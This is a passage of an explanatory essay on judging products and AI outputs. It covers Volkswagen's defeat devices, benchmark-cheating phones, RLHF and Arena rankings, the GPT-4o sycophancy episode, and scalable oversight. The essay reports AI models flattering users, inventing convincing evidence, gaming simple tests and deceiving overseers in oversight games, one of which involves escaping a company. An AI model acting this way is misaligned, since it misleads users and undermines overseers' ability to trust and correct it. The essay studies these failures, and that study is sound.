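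Other remedies had weaker effects. Letting buyers track how each seller had treated them cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but made no difference once liability or verifiability applied. Letting buyers choose among competing sellers lowered the average price of the expensive service from 7.3 to 5.7 units and raised trade from 45% to 73%. But sellers gave an inadequate service more often, in 73% of cases, up from 53%, and total gains stayed about the same.

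In laboratory experiments, second opinions reduced unnecessary treatment, but the savings exceeded the cost of searching only when that cost was low. Field experiments have been less encouraging. A patient with healthy teeth visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. On some visits he mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website for other dentists' opinions. The rate of needless recommendations was 27% on those visits and 29% on the others, a difference that could be chance. In Germany, telling computer repair shops that another expert had already looked at the machine neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. Repairers may assume that a customer on a second visit is tired of searching and will accept whatever they say. Both field experiments tested only whether mentioning another opinion changes what experts do, so a patient who actually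 collects three opinions may still avoid a needless filling.

### Half-informed customers and online ratings

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether customers who had read up on a problem got a better deal at German computer repair shops. Customers who mentioned a vague diagnosis they had found online paid more on average than those who just asked for a repair.

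Online ratings did better, helping customers find shops that did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on sites that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. This is surprising, because reviewers can judge whether a shop was friendly and prompt but can rarely tell whether a repair was necessary. Perhaps friendly, prompt shops also tend to be honest about which repairs are needed. If so, ratings would be useful as long as dishonest shops don't learn to be equally friendly.

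Customers can also reward the wrong thing on purpose. California requires drivers to have their cars' emissions inspected, and Hubbard (2001) found in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* that drivers were 30% more likely to return to an inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Firms that failed more cars overall also attracted less business. Reputation strongly affected firms' business, but it rewarded leniency, because most drivers want a pass and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the inspector.

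## Diesel cars and phone benchmarks: products that recognise the test

Californian drivers who wanted to pass an emissions test had to find a lenient inspector, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars that could fool a strict one. Software in the engine computer detected the official test and ran the full pollution controls only during it. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the cars emitted up to 40 times the agency's legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog.

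### How the software detected a test

Laboratories test a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes, with frequent stops. Regulators publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test and every maker faces the same one. But as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*, makers then also know exactly what to look for to detect a test.

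Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using measurements such as the time and distance driven. A car following the official test pattern covers almost the same distance by each minute of every test, and a commuter in traffic would hardly ever match that pattern. When the readings didn't fit a test, the software turned off some of the emission controls.

The controls had drawbacks for owners and for Volkswagen. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which builds up in a filter. New York's attorney general alleged that in normal use this filter would last only 50,000 miles, but Volkswagen had to meet a 120,000-mile standard. Some cars had a trap that stored NOx for up to five minutes, after which the engine had to burn extra fuel to clear it. Others injected urea into the exhaust, so the urea had to be refilled.

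James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, admitted that he and others began designing the engine in about 2006. They turned to cheating when they realised they could not make it meet the stricter American limits, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*.

The detection was imperfect. According to DieselNet's account of a US indictment, when parts began to fail around 2012, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that cars were running in test mode on the road and straining the exhaust system. jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017) notes in a summary of Contag and colleagues' work that Passat software dated December 2014 also checked the steering wheel's angle. This helps identify a test because a car on rollers does not need to be steered.

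### Three cars on the road

The study that exposed Volkswagen was meant to show that diesels could be clean. European researchers had found that diesel cars exceeded Europe's NOx limits by four to seven times on some roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hoped to use cars built for America's stricter limits to show European lawmakers what was feasible. It hired West Virginia University to test three of them.

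The university's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), did not name the cars. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta with a NOx trap, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW that both used urea. The researchers rented two of the cars and got the Passat from a private owner. In spring 2013 they connected portable instruments in each car to its exhaust and drove on Californian roads. They also had the two Volkswagens tested in a state laboratory.

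| Average NOx, as a multiple of the limit | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues put the excess at roughly 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and 5 to 20 times for the Passat.

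The Jetta emitted about 45 times as much NOx in downtown Los Angeles as in the laboratory, even though engineers had based the original American laboratory test on nearly the same streets. The road test should have been easier in one respect, because it began with a warm engine, while the laboratory test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher.

Faulty instruments could not explain a gap this large. When the researchers used the portable equipment on the Passat in the laboratory, the equipment's NOx reading was within 20% of the laboratory's. The equipment and passengers made the Volkswagens about a tenth heavier than in the official test, but the BMW carried a bigger load and stayed fairly close to the limit on most routes. The BMW's result in the hills suggests that steep roads explain part of the Volkswagens' excess there.

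Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might use urea sparingly so that owners could refill it less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating. They had found no fault codes in any of the cars, and took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were "operating as intended". That inference is reasonable when a product's maker is not trying to fool the laboratory.

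### From the report to the admission

The researchers presented their data in March 2014 and finished the report in May. That December, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. The California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, kept investigating, according to slides from West Virginia University (2019).

On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the board that they had used a defeat device, the legal term for equipment or software that weakens emission controls in normal driving. The board and the EPA had demanded an explanation, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Volkswagen disclosed that three generations of its cars had separate settings meant to run only during certification tests. The regulators announced the violations on 18 September, 16 months after the report.

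The regulators' first notice covered four-cylinder cars from seven model years, 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* calls the cheating a "decade-long scheme", which is about right if we count from when the engine's design began.

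Regulators missed the software for so long partly because American rules did not require road tests for cars like these. Even the checks on cars that had done 50,000 miles took place on rollers, where the software could detect them. Regulators had reason to expect this kind of trick, since the EPA had sued Volkswagen over defeat devices on its 1973 models, and the company had settled for $120,000.

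### What owners could judge

Buyers could compare a Volkswagen's price with its rivals' and feel how well it accelerated on a test drive. They could also check its fuel use over a few tanks, and the road study suggests they would have been satisfied. The Jetta averaged 45 miles per gallon on the highway and 30 in cities, compared with 39 and 29 on its official label. The Passat also beat its highway figure, but fell about three miles per gallon short of its city figure.

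Owners could not measure NOx, and they would not have learned how much their cars emitted even after years of driving. Many may have cared about emissions, because Volkswagen advertised the cars as "clean diesel". But much of the harm fell on other people who breathed the exhaust. One car adds little, but D'Argenio and Köhl write that the combined effect of so many cars on health was statistically significant.

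Informing buyers better would not necessarily have solved the problem. Some would have refused to buy the car, but others might have accepted more pollution for lower running costs, much as Californian drivers favoured inspectors who passed their cars. A buyer's satisfaction is poor evidence about a product's effects on other people, even when the buyer knows about those effects.

### Phones that speed up for benchmarks

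Phone makers have used a similar trick on speed benchmarks. Huawei's Ascend P7 checked app names and turned on all its processor cores when it detected certain benchmarks, according to class slides headed *Huawei Ascend P7 Disqualified by FutureMark for Cheating 3DMark Benchmark Tests*. This raised scores by up to 28%. Futuremark, which published the 3DMark benchmark, removed the phone's scores from its site.

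In 2018 the publisher, by then part of UL, removed four more Huawei phones from its rankings, including the P20 Pro. It had compared the public version of its benchmark with a private version that the phones did not recognise. Scores on the public version were up to 47% higher, according to Engadget's *Huawei was caught cheating on phone benchmarks (updated)*.

A difference of 47% can easily change which phone a buyer chooses. Suppose a phone would normally score 1,000 but scores 1,470 when it detects the benchmark. It then beats a rival whose true score is 1,300, and a buyer who picks the higher score gets a phone that is 23% slower in normal use. Adding a list of app names to the software costs far less than designing a processor that is 47% faster.

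Phone makers have argued that everyone wants their product to do its best in a test, and that the phones stay within their official maximum speeds. Huawei also said that its software automatically switches to high performance when it detects a demanding task. Private benchmarks are a good test of that explanation because they give the phone the same task under another name, so a phone responding only to the work would speed up for both the public and private versions. PhoneArena's *300 tests later, these phone makers were found to indeed cheat* describes a set of about 300 runs in which some phones sped up for the public versions and some became almost too hot to hold.

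The practice has continued. In April 2026, UL removed Nubia's RedMagic 11 Pro and 11 Pro+ from the 3DMark rankings after running its own tests. The Japanese YouTube channel Saityo had noticed the problem first, according to Low's *REDMAGIC 11 Pro Series Smartphones Caught Cheating In 3DMark, Results Delisted*. The phone reached 55°C in the standard version of a stress test and overheated before finishing. The channel also found a huge performance gap between the standard app and a disguised copy, according to Android Authority's *These gaming phones got busted for cheating* (2026).

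Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026) reports that Nubia called the boosts "transparent" and that UL disagreed. A reviewer at PhoneArena had used the phone every day for more than six months and could not fault it. He thought a boost that owners switched on themselves would probably not have counted as cheating. His experience is good evidence that the phone is fast enough for him, but it can't show whether the phone deserved its place in the rankings.

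### Why an accurate test can fail

The tests gave correct readings in both cases. The Jetta emitted half the permitted NOx on the rollers, and the phones ran faster during the benchmark. The mistake was to assume that the products would behave the same way in ordinary use.

Suppose 10 of every 100 car models pollute too much, and a laboratory test catches nine of them without failing any clean ones. Only one of the 91 models that pass is dirty, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dirty from 10% to about 1%. If the makers of all ten dirty models install software that detects the test and lowers emissions during it, all 100 models pass. A buyer then learns nothing from a pass, even though the laboratory's instruments are as accurate as before.

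When a product detects a test, repeating the test only makes people more confident in the wrong answer. The Passat's three official laboratory tests gave very similar results, all far below what the car emitted on most roads. Repetition is more useful for a noisy test, such as the one for sunscreen, because averaging more results usually brings the answer closer to the truth.

Products that recognise the test are a concrete example of work made to deceive the judge, which Leike raises as a caveat. AI models that notice they are being tested raise a similar problem.

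Investigators can also catch a cheat by reading the software. Contag and colleagues built a program to search 926 versions of engine-computer code, covering eight years of cars, and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. They also found a timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, and strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had created the code that both Volkswagen and Fiat enabled. But they were searching for a known type of defeat device, after Volkswagen had confessed, and they relied on technical documents that had reached websites for car enthusiasts. Finding an unknown trick without such help would probably be much harder.

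### What it cost to expose the fraud

The ICCT paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the study, though the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 cars in the US, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It had also agreed to pay about $11 billion to compensate buyers and fund a trust to reduce NOx, according to the department's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, an engineering firm that took part in the conspiracy.

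These payments total $15.3 billion, about 220,000 times the cost of the study. That is about $26,000 per affected car, compared with 12 cents per car for the study. The comparison is rough, because penalties and compensation don't directly measure the harm, and the study's $69,000 cost probably leaves out the state laboratory's work and the regulators' later investigation. Even so, a small team with the right measurements exposed one of the world's largest carmakers for far less than it costs to develop a car. This is strong evidence that evaluating can be much cheaper than generating, even when the maker tries to deceive the evaluator.

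The low cost makes it more striking that nobody had done it years earlier. Luck also played a part. Carder and colleagues had planned to test cars around their university and in northern Florida, but moved to southern California because they could find suitable cars there, and this let them use the state's laboratory. Without the laboratory's results, they could not have shown that the same cars were clean on rollers but dirty on the road, and the regulator might have been slower to get involved.

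Afterwards, the researchers suggested more road tests, and laboratory tests with "surprise" driving patterns or patterns that regulators change from time to time. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission controls by testing the car, without access to its code. UL's private benchmarks work on the same principle as surprise driving patterns, and they work only while phone makers cannot recognise them.

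## Chatbots: when users' preferences shape the product

Volkswagen's engineers set out to beat a test, but a chatbot can become very good at pleasing its judges without anyone planning it, because developers train it on people's choices. When a ChatGPT user gives an answer a thumbs-up, OpenAI can use that click to make similar answers more likely. A shopper's choice between two phones changes neither phone, and the maker can respond only with a later model.

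Phone makers also study what sells, but their engineers have to work out what buyers liked and then build it. Chatbot training doesn't require anyone to work out what people liked, because it strengthens whatever features of the answers correlated with approval, including ones nobody at the company has noticed. If the people judging the answers share a weakness, such as trusting a confident tone, training will tend to produce answers that exploit it.

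### How RLHF turns choices into behaviour

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps in RLHF. In the first, people judge the chatbot's answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt.

Next, the developer trains a second AI system, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. For each prompt and answer, it produces a single number, the reward. If answer A has reward *a* and answer B has reward *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

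1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

When two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. This is the Elo formula from the phone camera votes on a different scale, with a lead of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

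In the last step, the chatbot answers many more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, which keeps the method affordable. Developers usually add a penalty if the chatbot moves too far from its earlier behaviour, because it could otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well.

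Suppose a chatbot answers a type of question in two ways, equally often. One answer is plain and correct, and the other is confident but contains an error. Raters who can't check the facts prefer the confident one 60% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, training that fully succeeds multiplies the odds of the confident answer by e^(0.41/*β*). With *β* at 0.1, the odds rise from even to about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the faulty answer 98% of the time, although raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

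The same arithmetic can also help users. If raters prefer the correct answer 60% of the time, the trained chatbot gives the correct answer 98% of the time. Raters don't have to be very accurate, as long as they are right more often than wrong about each kind of question. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but training amplifies mistakes that most raters share.

### Ranking chatbots by blind votes

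Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, started at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. In June 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Arena first used Elo ratings, then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot one score and uses the preference formula above to predict which of two chatbots will win a vote. The scores are fitted to all the votes together rather than one vote at a time.

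In the text ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's newly listed Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). With a 24-point lead, Carbon should win only about 53% of their contests, ignoring ties. Fable 5.2 tied with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been listed since February. Yet Fable 5.2 led Arena's rankings for web development and for agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). Perhaps everyday prompts are now too easy to separate the strongest models, or voters can't tell which answer is better.

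The votes are also valuable to the companies whose products they rank. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena earns about $100 million a year at its current rate by selling evaluations to AI developers and other firms. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its votes, combined with scores for explicit criteria. This lifted one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place in the live ranking, which is based on the same kind of votes.

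### Length, style and formatting

Even when the brand is hidden, an answer's style can influence voters. Arena acknowledges that a long answer full of facts may win the vote because it seems comprehensive, even if it contains more errors. Training can encourage such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that in work by Singhal and colleagues, a model trained to match votes on the question site Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers.

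Arena tries to correct for such effects with a method it calls style control, which adds terms for features such as length to the prediction formula. If longer answers win more often whichever model writes them, the length term captures that advantage, which keeps it out of the models' scores. Arena uses the same technique against other biases. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it corrected one set of votes for a tendency to favour the answer on the left.

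The correction can go too far, because some questions need long answers and a good model will write them. It also misses any feature nobody has thought to measure. Counting words and bold headings is easy, but measuring whether an answer sounds too certain is much harder.

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". According to Surge AI, the model replied with a list of options, bold text and emojis when asked for the time. Surge AI also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It sells its own rating data, so it has a reason to criticise free votes, and its reviewers may have had different tastes from the voters. But the Maverick entry is hard to explain unless Meta expected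 style to win votes.

### The dispute over private testing

Developers could also test several versions in secret and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

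Picking the best of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. A sunscreen maker could benefit from luck in the same way by repeating tests until a laboratory gave a high enough SPF. To measure this effect in chatbots, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

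LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by choosing the highest of several scores. The stronger reply was that Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. If a high score was luck, fresh votes will bring it down.

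The size of the advantage is also disputed. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing ten versions could add about 100 points, although another passage of their paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena said the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed, and estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena's figure is easier to defend, but even 11 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model in the November 2026 ranking to fourth.

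Private testing also gives developers more prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited.

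LMArena replied that the result is little evidence of how people would vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. Singh and colleagues noted that the test has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But that correlation comes from models that weren't trained on this mix of data, and it might not hold for a model that was. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train for Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many votes such training would win.

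Arena has since adopted some of the suggested changes. It lists retired models publicly, and since September 2025 it has marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Its April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions, get the results privately and receive conversation data to improve their models. The preliminary label deals fairly well with scores inflated by luck, but it doesn't stop a developer from selecting the version whose style voters like most. Arena sees helping developers find their best models as one of the ranking's purposes.

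### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the same weakness in its own product. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

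The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks probably made this worse because users can favour agreeable answers.

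Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing it with the old version, and the small group of users who got the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to release the new version.

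On the night of Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI responded to early use and feedback by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

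The A/B test measured which product users preferred, roughly as the phone example does with shoppers, but users preferred the version that was worse for them. OpenAI corrected the problem within days, while Apple took about eleven months to explain why it had slowed old iPhones, and sunscreen makers kept weak products on sale for years. OpenAI could act quickly because flattery is visible in the text and because it could replace the product for everyone at once. A model that had become slightly better at defending false statements would have been much harder to notice.

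OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In effect, it decided that the judgment of testers should sometimes outweigh that of users.

Evidence that raters reward agreement predates the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data published by Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Training chatbots to satisfy models of those preferences sometimes made their answers less truthful.

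### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

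Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. In a pilot study, the judges had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After |
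|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, judges approved more of the models' answers, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. In the first reading experiment, the judges then did worse than chance. In the programming experiment, the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and nine of the ten judges still made more errors, so carelessness does not explain the result.

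The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the three to five tests judges typically tried. Nobody had told either model to deceive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models improved and misled judges far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

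The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even by 2024 standards. OpenAI says it trains its models on several signals, including correctness and safety, so a large developer's product may go wrong less easily than a model trained on one flawed reward. The programming result is also less surprising than it looks, because the training rewarded programs for passing simple tests whether or not they worked.

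The reading judges had only three minutes, and a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps 15 minutes to read carefully. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. So people could evaluate these answers well, but not at the speed of a quick vote.

### Whether people can spot errors in 2026

Later studies have tested how well people find errors in AI output, but without comparing the same model before and after RLHF. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to judge statements about what must be true when a piece of code finishes. They were much better at recognising correct statements than at catching incorrect ones. They took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect statement and 97 when they accepted one. For correct statements, they took about the same time whether they judged rightly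 or wrongly.

This suggests that extra time helps but doesn't prove it, because people who spot a problem may then spend longer confirming it. The participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they would not have known when to take more time. The business students who chose index funds, by contrast, had at least some sense of how well they had done.

Even experts miss many errors when they evaluate AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They often disagreed with a bad rating without changing their own, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The low revision rate is less worrying than the low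 detection rate, because it made sense for experts who had already reached a sound view to keep it.

Long answers are harder to check. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) studied answers to questions about scientific papers and found that some wrong answers included background or speculation that hid the main error. The same material can make an answer look thorough to a voter.

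For a ranking launched in July 2026, Arena had AI agents check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 contests against the web. It found only a weak positive correlation between people's preference for a model and the accuracy of its claims. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer contained five claims. If errors were independent, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The real share may be lower because errors probably cluster in harder topics.

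Preference scores have risen over time for nearly every company's models, but Arena found that only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small models, where approval rose but correctness hardly did. Arena's finding can't show that training on preferences is the cause, since developers change many things between models and the AI fact-checkers also make mistakes. A weak correlation is also partly to be expected, because a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but doesn't satisfy users. Users can combine accuracy with preference in the ranking, but this option was off by default at launch.

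### Where preferences are a good guide

Preference training has also made chatbots far more useful. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits RLHF with much of the improvement in usability that came with ChatGPT, but warns that it also makes models more persuasive. People can judge fairly well whether an answer is clear, polite and relevant. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

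Votes can agree with another measure partly because that measure was built from votes. In July 2026, Arena started ranking new models with a reward model that predicts votes, and it reports a correlation above 0.98 between the resulting rankings and later human votes. This shows that voters' preferences are highly predictable, but the reward model was trained on earlier votes, so it probably shares the voters' blind spots.

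Web development provides better evidence. The two models that voters ranked highest for web development in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, also came first and second in Arena's agent ranking, IT之家 reported. The agent ranking relies less on votes and more on what happens during the work, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the model. Both rankings come from one company's users, but they measure different things. Voters may also be better at judging web pages because they can see whether a page works.

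When a person notices an error, pointing it out can help even a strong model fix it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), researchers planted errors in answers and asked models to improve the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7% with no feedback and 90.9% when a simulated user said what was wrong without giving the right answer. The simulated user knew where the error was, which real users often don't.

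## What AI oversight designs ask of the judge

People can correct a chatbot's answer only if they notice what is wrong with it. But developers also want AI systems to do work in which most users, and perhaps most experts, would not notice mistakes. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor, either a person or a less capable model, supervise a stronger system. The main proposals differ in what the judge has to get right.

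### Four designs

In direct human rating, a person scores an output or picks the better of two, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. This takes fairly few judgments. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 50,000 comparisons, according to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, so the claim that evaluating takes less work than generating is fairly safe here. But because training amplifies mistakes that most raters share, raters have to be right more often than wrong on every kind of question the model will face.

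According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018. This method gives raters AI assistants to help them judge a model's work, such as its review of a large program for security holes.

1. People rate reviews of single functions, which are short enough to check by hand. The ratings train an assistant that reviews functions.
2. People rate reviews of whole files. The assistant points to functions that look wrong, and people check those points before they give a rating. These ratings train a better assistant.
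3. People use the better assistant to rate reviews of the whole program.

People must be able to judge each assistant's help separately, so that they can trace any rating back to something a person has checked. For example, if an assistant that reviews individual functions never learned to notice some type of security hole, the people who use its reviews to rate whole programs will probably miss that type too.

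Leike's early evidence was an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws. OpenAI also compared the flaws a model could detect with the flaws it pointed out when asked. The difference was small, which suggests that the model pointed out most of the flaws it could detect, but the difference did not shrink in larger models.

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out, much as Christiano recognised the air leakage problem after denkenberger raised it. Debate works only if that particular judge usually favours honest arguments over dishonest ones.

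Some false claims are hard to refute. For example, it is easy to claim that a large number is prime, but an opponent may need enormous effort to find a divisor. Leike's answer, for recursive reward modelling, was to reject any work that comes without evidence people can follow, even if the work is correct. This wastes some good work, but the judge then only has to avoid accepting bad work, which is easier than also having to avoid rejecting good work.

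In automated alignment research, AI systems choose ideas, run experiments and write up the results, and people decide which results to build on. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats conceptual work as harder to evaluate than experimental work, which at least produces data. He also distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it, which people can do by, for example, monitoring the system while it works.

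### How oversight fails as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer faces a model trying to defeat oversight. They used Chatbot Arena scores as a rough measure of general ability and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model scoring 400 points higher. A model with that lead would be expected to win about 91% of votes against the weaker one, and the lead is many times the gap between the leading models in Arena's text ranking.

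| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success when 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out with other players who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is by far the highest, but it is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. The other rates come from fitted lines rather than from games at exactly that gap. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

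One hopeful result from the backdoor game was that stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. However, the backdoors were simple enough that people would often have found them obvious.

The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the total gap is *D* points and the chain has *n* equal steps. Suppose also that an overseer would be *A* points ahead in the game against an opponent of equal general ability. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

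(1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)))^*n*

| Steps across a 400-point gap | Game favours neither side (*A* = 0) | Game favours the overseer (*A* = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In a game that favours neither side, adding steps makes oversight worse. Where the game favours the overseer, a second step helps a little, but further steps begin to make oversight worse. Recursive reward modelling faces a similar trade-off, so it needs evaluation to be considerably easier than generation at every level. The formula also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If an overseer misses a flaw in a model, that model might pass the flaw on to the next one and then fail to detect it there.

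### When a critic helps a weaker judge

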